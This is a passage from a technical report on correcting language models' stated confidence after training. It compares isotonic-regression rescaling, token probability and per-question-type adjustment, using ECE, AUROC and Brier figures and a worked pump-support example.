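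The study did not measure stated confidence, so it doesn't show whether these students are better calibrated. Searching could even worsen calibration where it fails, since Xuan and colleagues found that a search tool made a model more confident in its mistakes. It would therefore make sense to combine this training with one of the corrections to the confidence figure.

### Rescaling after training

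The easiest correction adjusts the student's stated confidence without changing the student itself. A developer collects questions with known answers, measures how often the student is right at each level of stated confidence, and replaces each figure with the measured accuracy. If answers marked "90%" are right 60% of the time, the user sees "60%". Isotonic regression, a common way to do this, finds the adjustment that best fits the data without reversing the order of any two figures.

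Rescaling works very well on questions like those used to fit it. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, isotonic regression cut Qwen3-14B's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.178 to 0.013. The student trained on the probe's estimate for each reply had an ECE of 0.024. On the three other tests, isotonic regression left an ECE of 0.274, compared with 0.113 for that student. It also left AUROC on TriviaQA at 0.825, compared with the student's 0.928, because rescaling that preserves the order of the confidence scores can't improve how well they rank correct replies above incorrect ones.

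The limits are most severe for a student that always states the same confidence, because any adjustment turns equal inputs into equal outputs. Suppose the pump student states 98% whenever it answers, and is right on 98% of questions about fitting filters and 51.8% of questions about warranties. If the two kinds are equally common, rescaling turns every 98% into about 75%, which is about 23 points too low for filters and too high for warranties.

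Even so, rescaling is hard for the other methods to beat. After two rounds of SDFT, Qwen3-8B stated a confidence of 1.0 almost every time on tool use and had a Brier score of 0.353. Replacing every stated confidence with the model's accuracy of 64.7% would have improved the score to 0.228, better than the 0.264 of the student trained with CaOPD in both rounds. But because the rescaled figures would all be the same, they would not help find mistakes, whereas the CaOPD student retained some ability to rank its answers.

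A developer can get past this limit by using more than the student's stated confidence. Token probability is an obvious candidate, since it is calibrated in the pump student even though the stated confidence is not. But it can fail for a model that reasons first, because the model has often settled on an answer before writing it. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, the probability of Qwen3-14B's answer tokens had an ECE of 0.695 on the three other tests, even worse than its stated confidence. An adjustment that also used the length of the reasoning and the number of hesitations had an ECE of 0.042 on TriviaQA but 0.332 elsewhere.

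The developer could sample the pump student several times and use how often it gives an answer as its confidence in that answer, but this would take several times as much compute per answer. It would take less compute to fit a separate adjustment for each kind of question that the developer can recognise from its wording. Messages that ask about a warranty without giving a date of sale would then get a confidence of about 52%, and questions about fitting filters would stay at 98%.
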